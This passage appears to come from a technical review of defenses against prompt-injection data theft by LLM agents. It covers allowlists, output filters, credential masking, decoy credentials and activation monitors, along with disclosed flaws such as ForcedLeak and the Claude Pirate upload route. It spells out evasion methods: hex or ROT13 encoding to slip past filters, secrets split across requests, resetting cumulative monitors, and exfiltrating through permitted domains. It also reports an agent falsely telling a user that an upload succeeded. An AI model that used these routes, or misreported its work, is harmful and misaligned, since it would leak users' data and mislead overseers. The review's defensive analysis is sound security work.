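The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no additional security rules. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. Hostile text in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the second agent included it in its instructions to the third. The third agent treated those instructions as a trusted user request and also emailed the summary to the attacker.

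Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. The 0.2% average is low, but the applicant example shows that protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system is secure.

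## Experiments on blocking outbound requests

In theory, an allowlist that covers every outbound route stops a direct callback regardless of what the model writes. Experiments can measure how often a model tries to send the data and how much useful work the restrictions prevent.

### A page summary that leaks a secret

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay tested an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web page the user mentions. They ran it on local machines with qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The user always asked for a summary of a page, and the agent's context contained a made-up secret. The page contained instructions for the agent to check its connection by making a web request that included the secret. A server standing in for the attacker's recorded each request it received.

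The researchers hid the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the researchers requested the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 configurations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply looked harmless. A monitor that reads only the final answer would have missed these attacks, but a proxy would have seen the request.

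The 88.1% figure counts requests to the server, whatever they contained. Lan and colleagues also report Leak@1, the share of runs in which the first request contained at least part of the secret. Their results for the 16 configurations add up to 295 such runs, or 61%. Other runs may have leaked the secret in a later request.

Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the attacks were simple. But they also say the setup favored the attacker, since the secret was already in the context and the system prompt contained no security rules. These choices bias the rate in opposite directions, so 88.1% is neither a lower nor an upper bound for deployed agents.

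### Prompt rules, an allowlist and content filters

The team then compared defenses, running each condition 30 times. Every run used the easiest attack, with the instruction in the page body and the secret sent whole.

| Defense | Model tried to send | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web text | 100% | 100% |
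| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The hardened prompt told the model to treat web content as data and to follow only the user, but the agent still leaked in 20 of 30 runs. Delimiters, tags that mark outside text as untrusted, made no difference by themselves. Adding them to the hardened prompt reduced the number of runs with leaks to 17, a change that could be due to chance.

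Any working filter would have matched the allowlist's zero, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not among the four permitted domains. The more useful result is that the model attempted the leak in all 30 runs and the filter stopped it without relying on the model. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could instead use a compromised legitimate site or an open redirect on a trusted one, but they didn't test either against the allowlist.

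The paper's "redirect detection" filter blocks numeric addresses, eight domain endings such as .xyz, and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". It doesn't follow redirects. The example attacks in the paper send data to a path named `/collect`, which probably explains the zero. An attacker could avoid that match by renaming the path.

The keyword filter blocks addresses that contain words such as "secret" or "api_key". It blocked something in only 23.3% of runs, which Lan and colleagues attribute to the model sometimes encoding the secret. But an encoded secret would have passed the filter and reached the server, so this explanation contradicts the table, which shows that nothing reached the server.

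The entropy filter flags strings that seem random. It calculates the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string, and blocks values longer than 10 characters that score above 4.0. The filter would let through the paper's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`. In that key, 14 characters occur once and two occur three times, so its entropy is 14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3), or about 3.85. A hexadecimal string uses at most 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4.0, and an agent could get any secret past this filter by writing it in hexadecimal.

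Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but they show no mechanism for this. The filter checks a request after the model has written it, and the described setup gives the model no information that the filter exists. Without the filter, the model attempted the leak in 30 of 30 runs, so a drop to zero points to some other difference, perhaps in the prompt or in how the program counted attempts. The row can't be used as evidence about entropy filters until that difference is found.

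### Secrets split across requests

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 99.2% of runs when it had to send the secret whole and in 77.1% when it had to send it in four pieces. A small model has to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls, and a stronger model would probably do this better.

Leak@1 fell much further, from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues count even a single fragment of the secret as a leak, so a low score means either that the first request contained no part of the secret or that the measuring program failed to recognize the part it contained. They interpret the drop as stealth, but if the first request contained no part of the secret, the attack was failing.

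The figure for the first three requests, Leak@3, is impossible under the same definition. Any run that leaks in the first request also leaks in the first three, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But the paper reports a Leak@3 of 15.8%, or about 38 runs, even though 63 runs leaked in the first request.

The paper also defines a completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrive, but doesn't report it, so readers can't tell how often the attacker could have rebuilt the secret. Even the pieces in the worked example don't make up the whole key, because four fragments of four characters each cover only 16 of its 20 characters.

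Splitting a secret across several requests is still a serious problem for content inspection. Lan and colleagues didn't test their content filters against split secrets, but the rules would predictably miss them, because fragments such as `SECR` and `ET_A` contain none of the forbidden words and are too short for the entropy check. To catch them, a filter would have to combine requests over a whole session, and even then the attacker could encode the pieces or mix them with harmless traffic. An allowlist blocks a request to an unlisted server whether it carries a fragment or the whole key. For permitted destinations, Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests with one another and limiting how many a session can make.

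### How rewording changes the result

qwen2.5:7b also appears in the experiments by Rahman and Kim, whose agent writes a single action after reading one page. They paired each hostile page with a clean version and counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after the clean page and leaked it after the hostile one. Ten types of attack used fairly open wording, such as a direct command, a hidden instruction or a false search result. A second set took one of these types and added seven rewordings, which presented the secret as a checksum or a configuration value, for example, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one.

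| Model | Ten openly worded types | Reworded set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Rewording raised the average success rate sharply on every model except Mistral 7B, but results varied widely between wordings. For example, the configuration-value page worked every time on GPT-4o but never on GPT-4o mini. Two identical runs on GPT-4o produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 trials, so gaps of that size between conditions could be due to chance.

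The same qwen model leaked in 10% of trials with open wording but contacted the attacker's server in nearly all single-request runs of *Silent Egress*. In those runs, the hostile text presented the leak as a connection check, and the agent had no rule protecting the secret. Testing a model with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Small changes to the hostile page could also affect whether the agent leaked the secret. Rahman and Kim took a page that worked every time and changed only the name of the field where the agent was supposed to put the secret and the page's short reason for including it. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 0 of 20 trials with names that described it as a credential, and in 10 of 40 with neutral names such as a request ID. The page's wording therefore seemed to trigger the model's caution more than the policy did.

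### Which defenses closed the gap

A stricter policy worked on GPT-4o, but only with very broad wording. When the policy prohibited sending the secret "in any form", the reworded attacks failed in all 120 trials. When it listed forbidden behaviors without that phrase, 48.8% of them succeeded.

Rahman and Kim compared other defenses on an agent built with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defense | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
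|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Web text in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 32.5% |
| Destination allowlist | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Results vary too much between runs for the order of the top three rows to be meaningful, but none of the three is close to zero. SecAlign stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, so it was set up correctly. It failed here because it was trained to resist a different kind of attack.

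The last design is a simplified version of CaMeL, in which the planner never sees the page and the reader never sees the secret. Rahman and Kim say that both zero results are true by construction. The paper reports the split design's result on openly worded attacks as 0 leaks in 100 trials in one place and 1 in another. The agent still wrote a usable summary for 9 of 10 clean pages, but summarizing is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on the page's content.

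The researchers also built an output filter that searched outgoing requests for the secret. On GPT-4o, 56.7% of attacks that asked for the secret in various forms succeeded without the filter and 50.0% with it, because the model could reverse or encode the text. A second version undid the expected encodings before searching, and none of those attacks succeeded. They then tried ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The second version had no rule for ROT13, so every attack that used it succeeded. Adding a rule would fix that case, but the attacker can pick another encoding.

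#### Why ChatGPT leaked nothing

Rahman and Kim also tried four hostile wordings on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials, although pages with some of the same wordings had worked up to 100% of the time on GPT-4o through the API.

The two tests measured different things. The API agent could leak data through a tool that posted to an outside address, while in the ChatGPT test, a leak meant that the secret appeared in the reply. The product may also use a different model, a stricter system prompt, a filter on web pages or a separate injection detector. For one wording, ChatGPT said the page contained only a placeholder and refused to reveal the secret, which suggests that it recognized the attack rather than blocking the output. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't name a cause. Zero leaks in 48 attempts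 is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4% for these attacks.

### When the attacker uses a permitted destination

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested the case that *Silent Egress* left out. Their coding agent, which ran on a local Gemma model, sometimes had to upload a status report to an approved service. The injected instructions were to add a secret to the upload, send data to an unapproved service or change a protected file. They ran each of the 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless tasks twice.

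| Controls | Attacks that caused harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on destinations and protected files | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Rules and sandbox, with approved uploads sent from outside it | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for lines copied from secret files | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

Without controls, the agent leaked the secret six times, four of them through the approved service. With the destination rule, it leaked the secret four times. Cutting off the network stopped all the leaks, but every harmless task that needed an upload then failed. Those tasks made up exactly half of the harmless runs, so the 50% loss doesn't estimate how much ordinary work would fail.

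The line check blocked any upload containing a complete line from a secret file. In one attack task, the agent sent the secret's value without the variable name that came before it in the file. The upload contained no complete line, so the check allowed it both times.

In a small follow-up experiment, the agent could send only a fixed public status message. The rule blocked both attacks. It also blocked both legitimate reports, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. After each refusal, the agent told the user that the upload had succeeded. A more tolerant version of the rule accepted the legitimate reports and still blocked the attacks. Such a rule works when the message is known in advance, but the online shop's agent has to write a new pull request for every bug.

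*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the whole agent, so its results don't depend on the model's behavior. Of 74 attacks, 56 succeeded against a tool allowlist combined with the kind of command sandbox that current agents use. Only two succeeded against Commey's own system, in which a broker handles every file, program and network request. Both hid an encoded secret in traffic to a permitted destination, even though the broker scans requests for known secret formats. The system completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Many of the attacks target files or programs, so the rate of 2 in 74 doesn't measure egress control alone.

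### Stronger models and attackers who adapt

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access restrictions reduced task success for 12 much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when there was no attacker. The strictest policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains with read-only system files and no administrator rights. On the 82 command-line tasks that could still be solved under this policy, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

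Most of that loss probably came from removing administrator rights, which alone lowered success to 66.9%. The allowlist and the other added restrictions together lowered it by only 1.8 points more. Only one task became impossible purely because of a blocked domain. For the others, the required software or an equivalent was available from a permitted host. But looking for alternatives takes time and money, and under the full policy the average cost per task rose for every model, by between 16% and 167%. A list as short as the shop's three hosts would presumably block more work, while a list of 205 domains gives an attacker more places to send data.

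An attacker who knows the defense can also tailor an attack to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Progent, which checks tool calls against rules rather than filtering network traffic. A model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them during a task, so the researchers tried to convince that model that the harmful action was already authorized. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6%, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under ordinary attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

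None of these experiments combines a leading model with an attacker who adapts to a hostname allowlist.

### How much a zero proves

If a model never attempts a leak in 30 runs, the true rate of attempts for that setup could still be nearly 10%, using a one-sided 95% bound. More runs would narrow the range. Repeating the same request to test an allowlist, however, adds almost no information, because the filter gives the same result each time. A better test would vary the destination and the route, including redirects, shared servers and tools outside the sandbox.

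Researchers can also record a zero because they failed to detect a leak. In a separate test, Singh and Srinivasa searched uploads for the secret in several encodings and later found three leaks that the search had missed, all in configurations without a sandbox. Rahman and Kim's agent takes only one action, so it can't try another route after a refusal or split the secret across several requests.

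A successful attack is easier to interpret, because one ROT13 message that gets through, whichever model wrote it, shows that the filter can fail. But the percentages depend on the attacks and tasks the researchers chose, so they aren't estimates of how often a hostile bug report would succeed against the shop.

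## Experiments on masking

Researchers can test an allowlist by watching whether a request reaches a server. For masking, they have to search everywhere the agent's code could find the real credential and confirm that it isn't there. They also have to confirm that the credential still works, because the search would also find nothing if the vault were empty or broken.

### Searching a sandbox for the credential

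Corvic AI makes a vault for agents' credentials. Code in the sandbox names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and a component outside the sandbox adds the credential to the request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the vault in September 2026 using the company's own account (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). Their code ran inside the sandbox and searched likely places for credentials.

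| Where the code looked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | 20 variables, none resembling a credential |
| The system file that lists a process's variables | Readable, but no credential |
| 12 common credential files, and folders where platforms place secrets | None existed |
| Its own GitHub request, before sending | No login header |
| Google's and Amazon's addresses for temporary cloud credentials | No answer within six seconds |
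| Three echo services, which return whatever they receive | No credential in the response |
| OpenAI's API, which the connector doesn't cover | A refusal because the request had no credential |

The code then sent GitHub a request without a credential, and GitHub returned the details of the logged-in account. This positive control shows that the vault held a working credential and added it to the request. The echo services, which were negative controls, responded normally but without the credential, which shows that the sandbox had network access and the vault withheld the credential. All 16 probes produced the secure result that the researchers had specified in advance.

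The probes were spread over two experiments, each with one connector, and only the GitHub connector worked. The other was for FRED, a database of US economic statistics. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to put it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't get its data. Kenney and colleagues present this as a useful negative result because it shows that a vault can store a secret safely and still send it incorrectly.

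The failure also weakens part of the security result. Only the FRED experiment included a search of credential files, and no successful login confirmed that there was a working credential to find. The searches also relied on known credential formats and variable names that suggest a credential, so they could have missed an unusual or encoded key. None of the echo services was permitted to receive the credential, so the experiments tested whether the vault applies its host rule, but not whether a permitted host could send the credential back into the sandbox.

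Neither experiment included hostile text. Kenney and colleagues ran no prompt injection benchmark and call running one the most valuable next step. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In their judgment, the vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection only from 25 to 12 and for an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15.

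These two remain the largest because the vault doesn't limit what a credential permits or which actions an injected agent chooses. The scores are the vault makers' opinions, but the ranking is consistent with the distinction between possessing a credential and using it.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) tested whether its credential broker prevents both exposure and misuse of a secret, comparing it with two setups that gave the secret directly to the agent. Prompts asking for an API key obtained it every time from the direct setups and never with the broker. Prompts that tried to use the credential on a forbidden host or path failed in every trial, even without the broker, so the experiment can't show that the broker prevents misuse. The trials used scripts with fixed prompts rather than agents that could look for another way.

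Every legitimate request succeeded, and the broker added a median of only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request.

### Secrets that reappear in pieces

The same secret can appear many times in a coding agent's conversation. A command may print it inside a longer string, or two messages may each contain half of it. SlotGuard, Xia and Park's system for hiding secrets from the company running the model, uses two techniques to handle these cases.

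SlotGuard replaces a credential with a random string in the same format, so that a command containing the string still looks valid. In file paths, it masks the sensitive parts and keeps the useful ones. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which hides the user, the company and the subject but shows the folder and the file type. SlotGuard also keeps a graph for each session that links a protected value to its later appearances, including partial ones.

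Xia and Park planted 852 invented credentials in 200 sessions and counted how many remained readable or could be put back together:

| Method | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|
| Typed placeholders | 23.5% |
| Realistic substitutes without the graph | 23.5% |
| Realistic substitutes with the graph | 0% |

The whole difference comes from 200 cases in which the credential was split into parts. Both simpler methods missed all 200, and since 200 is 23.5% of 852, they must have caught all the others. The improvement in secrecy therefore comes entirely from the graph, not from the realistic format.

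The zero applies only to secrets in the forms that the researchers planted. The graph follows keywords and patterns, so it would probably miss a secret described in other words. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, the prototype failed to contain one, the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, where an administrator's private login key is usually stored.

The realistic format matters for getting work done. Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 synthetic tasks with different kinds of masking:

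| Model | No masking | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic labels replace every file path with the same word, so the model can't specify which file to open. Only five of the 200 tasks succeeded with these labels. A label that still looks like a path lets the model choose the right file, and a program on the user's machine then restores the masked parts of the path.

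In a smaller test, a small model completed ten of 12 tasks with all of SlotGuard's features and six when Xia and Park removed either the realistic credentials or the readable path endings. This suggests that both features help.

Three of the four models solved every task without masking, so the tasks were probably easy. A second test used material from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, and results with SlotGuard were again close to those without masking. But the models only had to select the right file, and the 160 items were variations on 40 file references. Neither test shows how masking affects a long repair in a real code repository.

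SlotGuard's adversary is a curious provider, which runs the model correctly but may keep the data it receives. The result of 0 in 852 therefore doesn't show whether SlotGuard prevents theft by an injected agent. Such an agent might get SlotGuard to restore the real credential in a request to the attacker. *PAAC* (2026), which lets a cloud model work with typed placeholders, likewise measures how much private data remains in the text sent to the cloud.

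### Decoy credentials as an alarm

A fake credential can also reveal an attempted theft. No legitimate task needs it, so if it appears in an agent's output, something has probably gone wrong. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, combined such decoys with two other monitors:

1. **Decoys:** a statistical model of real credential formats generates fakes, which go into the agent's context. A detector searches the agent's answers for them.
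2. **Activations:** before the model writes anything, a small classifier examines its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading. The classifier compares them with activations from harmless prompts and looks for signs that the model is about to use a credential.
3. **Running total:** a third monitor estimates how much each answer reveals about the secrets and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

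The second monitor is meant to catch secrets that the model encodes before sending. Encoding changes the output, but the model has to access the secret first. In a controlled test on one open model, the classifier separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly. It did less well on a mixture of public attack benchmarks:

| Monitors in use | Attacks detected | False alarms on harmless prompts |
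|---|---|---|
| Decoy detector | 30% | 0% |
| Decoys and running total | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation classifier | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three | 94% | 1.8% |

A false alarm rate of 1.8% is high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts the full system would catch 94 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

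Decoys work better when an attacker can't tell them from the real credential. If the context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is k/(m + k) × (1 − β), where β is the share of leaked decoys that the detector misses. With one real credential, four decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the chance is about 79%. If the context shows which credential opens the database, the attacker can ask for that one and avoid the decoys.

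Masking would raise the chance of detection to 99% under the same assumptions, because the context would contain no real credentials (m = 0) and the attacker could take only fakes. A realistic placeholder could itself serve as the decoy.

To test whether a monitor can detect slow leaks, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 conversations in which an attacker extracts a secret a little at a time. A monitor that judged each answer separately detected 12% of them. One that kept a running total of the estimated leakage across each conversation detected 90% and blocked no harmless conversations. But the estimate for one answer can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, so it takes at least three answers to reach a limit of 10 bits. An attacker can therefore get past this monitor by obtaining the whole key in one answer, and can also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

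The study's most serious limitation is that it excludes credentials in tool-call arguments. In the bug report example, the agent sends the credential out inside a command, then reports in its final answer only that it has fixed the bug. That answer contains nothing for the decoy detector or the running total to flag. The activation classifier might still flag the leak, since it runs before the model writes the command, but Chauhan and Revankar didn't test this. They call the omission a severe blind spot and suggest checking tool calls in the same way before running them. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

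Another experiment, in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), separates detection from prevention, although its attacker is an agent sent to break into a server rather than an injected assistant. The server had a debugging page that exposed a real key, and a small model used the key to export protected records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, the model failed in all 20. It also failed in all 20 when a decoy replaced the real key, but the decoy also made the attack detectable. The model used the decoy in 19 sessions, and the server then identified the model and cut off its access.

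In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a genuine leak, and the attacking agent took the real key without touching them. In a later trial, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy it found on the debugging page instead, and the server revoked its access. Although these were single trials with small models, they cast doubt on the assumption that only attackers touch decoys, so an automatic response should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's server blocked a client for 15 minutes.

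### Injected agents with masked data

The closest tests to the bug report example use personal data instead of credentials. Ma and colleagues ran an agent on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, with injected instructions to send the user's data to an attacker. They made 74 pairs of a task and an injection and compared three conditions:

| Treatment of personal data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
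| No masking | 74.3% |
| Masked, restored for any recipient | 68.9% |
| Masked, restored only for recipients named by the user | 63.5% |

The strictest rule lowered the rate by 10.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 23.0 points to an increase of 1.4, so chance could explain the difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that masking doesn't defend against this attack.

That conclusion concerns whether the agent obeys the injected instructions. The attack success rates evidently include attacks that delivered only a placeholder, because Ma and colleagues also report that attackers usually stole placeholders. In the banking tasks, real values reached a tool call in at most 8.3% of the protected cases. Counting the real values that reach the attacker would therefore measure masking better than the attack success rate does.

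Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP, which lets the model refer to private data by name and asks the user who may receive it. They tried seven injections on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP, while all seven succeeded on at least one task against an ordinary agent. Five succeeded on at least one task when a second model judged each tool call, and five did against Conseca, a system in which a model writes the security rules.

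This zero follows largely from the design, as it does with an allowlist. GAAP blocks any disclosure that the user hasn't permitted, and the researchers supplied both the permissions and the descriptions of each tool. The test confirms that the program enforces the permissions correctly, but it doesn't measure how often real users would approve the wrong request. Some injections also had few chances to work. One depended on a purchase with coupons, which occurs in only two of the 20 tasks.

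GAAP is for personal assistants that use tools with fixed inputs. Stanley and colleagues note that coding agents write their own shell scripts, which makes their contact with outside services harder to analyze. An injected agent could also use the shell to get around the detectors used for masking, by running a command that changes the spelling or spacing of the customer file before the result returns to the model. The detector would then have to recognize the altered text.

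Ma and colleagues measured how such changes affect detectors, though no agent made the changes in their tests. The best detector normally left 8.1% of private values readable, but changes to spelling or word structure raised this to between 45.5% and 72.9%. Inserting invisible characters exposed 99.7% of the values that a simpler detector had previously caught.

None of these experiments tests a prompt-injected coding agent in a sandbox with a masked credential and a proxy that can restore it, which is the main gap in the evidence on masking. Kenney and colleagues looked for the credential without an injection, and Jin and colleagues used scripts. A direct test should count how often the real credential reaches the attacker and, separately, how often the agent uses it for the attacker through the proxy. It should also include an attacker who knows about the proxy and tries to make a permitted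 host reveal the credential.

### Secrecy and useful work

How much masking interferes with a task depends on what the model needs the value for. SlotGuard's realistic substitutes preserved nearly all task success, but in a test by Ma and colleagues, realistic substitutes hurt performance the most. They had an agent complete 200 office tasks, such as writing a message, and used a benchmark's judge model to score its helpfulness from 0 to 3. They also counted how many private identifiers reached the agent's final action.

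| Treatment | Helpfulness | Identifiers in the final action |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 2.42 | 13.7% |
| Typed placeholders, best detector | 2.21 | 3.1% |
| Realistic substitutes | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The disagreement probably arises because an agent only copies a credential, so any string in the right format works. But it reasons with names, dates and places, and an invented one can lead it to make a mistake. If this explanation is right, a coding agent should see realistic substitutes for credentials and typed labels for customer data.

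The timing of restoration matters less for helpfulness. Restoring values only for the final, authorized action left 1.6% of them readable in the agent's context, compared with 51.0% when the system restored them during planning. Ma and colleagues say this lowered helpfulness by 0.11 points, but late restoration scored higher in their own results, 2.26 against 2.15. The intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that late restoration did not measurably reduce helpfulness.

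Counting identifiers also leaves out what a reader can infer from the rest of the text. In a test by Ma and colleagues, people who read the masked text could still infer a given private fact in 24% to 53% of cases, depending on the masking method, compared with every case for unmasked text. Each method was tested on only 17 items, so these percentages are imprecise. An AI judge answering the same question agreed with the human reader barely more often than chance, which is a reason for caution about privacy studies that rely on such judges alone.

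GAAP's stronger guarantee comes with larger drawbacks. On AgentDyn, where tasks change as the agent works, it performed 10% worse than an ordinary agent. Some failures happened because GAAP makes the model write instructions before it has seen the data. In one task, the plan ruled out repeating a purchase, so the agent didn't retry when the shop asked for a one-time code and a second attempt. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. In another test, it asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, even with saved answers.

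The alternative to masking is to let the model see real values and rely on it to protect them. *TRAP* (2026) tested 22 models that had to use private data from a document but refuse requests to reveal it. Defenses written into the prompt reduced leaks but also significantly reduced accuracy.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) gave seven models invented, unmasked passwords and tested them with fake login pages. All seven, including Claude Opus 4.8, submitted private information to some of the fake pages, even when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox. Most defenses that reduced leaks also made the agents abandon genuine logins. The exception, in tests where the user asked for a login, was giving the model a list of trusted domains and telling it to check them. For most models, this reduced both leaks and abandoned genuine logins.

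A placeholder proxy performs a similar check outside the model, so a convincing fake page wouldn't receive the real password, but the proxy can't take the agent to the right page. Ahmed and colleagues included cases where a phishing email concerned a real task and the agent had the genuine address in its records. Depending on the model, agents ignored the fake link and logged in at the real site, without leaking anything, in 0% to 27.7% of these cases. Masking would protect the password in the other cases too, but the agent might still fail to complete the user's task, such as paying a bill.

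## Vulnerabilities found in deployed systems

Researchers have also broken egress controls and masking in deployed products. They usually report the flaw to the vendor privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Many flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalog, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

A disclosure shows that data could leave a particular version of a product by some route, but not how often attackers use that route or how often it works, because researchers publish the attempts that succeeded. Severity scores don't measure these frequencies. They rate how much harm an attack could do and how hard it is to carry out.

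Most of the disclosed flaws in egress control come down to one of four false assumptions:

- A permitted destination serves only the user.
- A permitted service doesn't contact other servers on an attacker's behalf.
- The filter covers every kind of traffic and reads each destination correctly.
- Requests start in a place where the filter can see them.

### Permitted destinations that also serve the attacker

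Claude's chat product can run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In October 2025 the sandbox's default network setting was "Package managers only", but the list of permitted domains also included api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's API. Anyone with an Anthropic account can store files through that API. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Johann Rehberger showed that hostile text in a document could make Claude use the attacker's API key to upload the user's latest conversation, so that the file appeared in the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

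The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt. Claude then kept refusing until he changed the hostile text, so the demonstration gives no success rate.

Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting program, but reversed that decision by October 30 and attributed it to a process error. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

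The route was still open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft in Cowork. The user had connected a folder of property documents, and the agent uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers without asking for approval. That test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in a separate test.

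#### Binding a destination to the customer's account

A path rule would not have stopped these uploads, because an upload to the attacker's account has the same host, method and path as one to the user's own account. Only the key differs, so the fix has to check whose account the request will reach.

Anthropic repaired Cowork with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" because it gives access to every function the domain offers.

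A proxy can also keep requests tied to the customer's account by overwriting the key. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the firewall in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, adds or replaces the login header on requests to a chosen site. If an injected prompt made the agent send the attacker's key in that header, the firewall would replace it, and the stolen file would go to the customer's own account. This protection fails if the site also accepts a key elsewhere in the request, such as in the web address.

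Account binding doesn't help the online shop with GitHub, where the injected agent can publish the customer file from the shop's own account.

#### Expired and shared domains

Salesforce's Agentforce, an agent for sales and customer service, trusted a domain that had expired. Noma Security published the flaw in September 2025 under the name ForcedLeak. An outsider could submit hostile text through a company's web form for sales inquiries, and the agent would later send customer data to the expired domain in an image URL.

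The ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce AI agent put customers' contact details, sales plans and internal messages at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4. The domain used in the exploit cost $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its image rules. It also released patches that stop its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). The new list of trusted addresses needs the same upkeep as the old one, because a domain on it can also expire.

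In a case that Willison recorded in January 2026, hostile text in one email made the email assistant Superhuman send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman trusted the form's domain, which worked as intended but which anyone could use to collect data. The company treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

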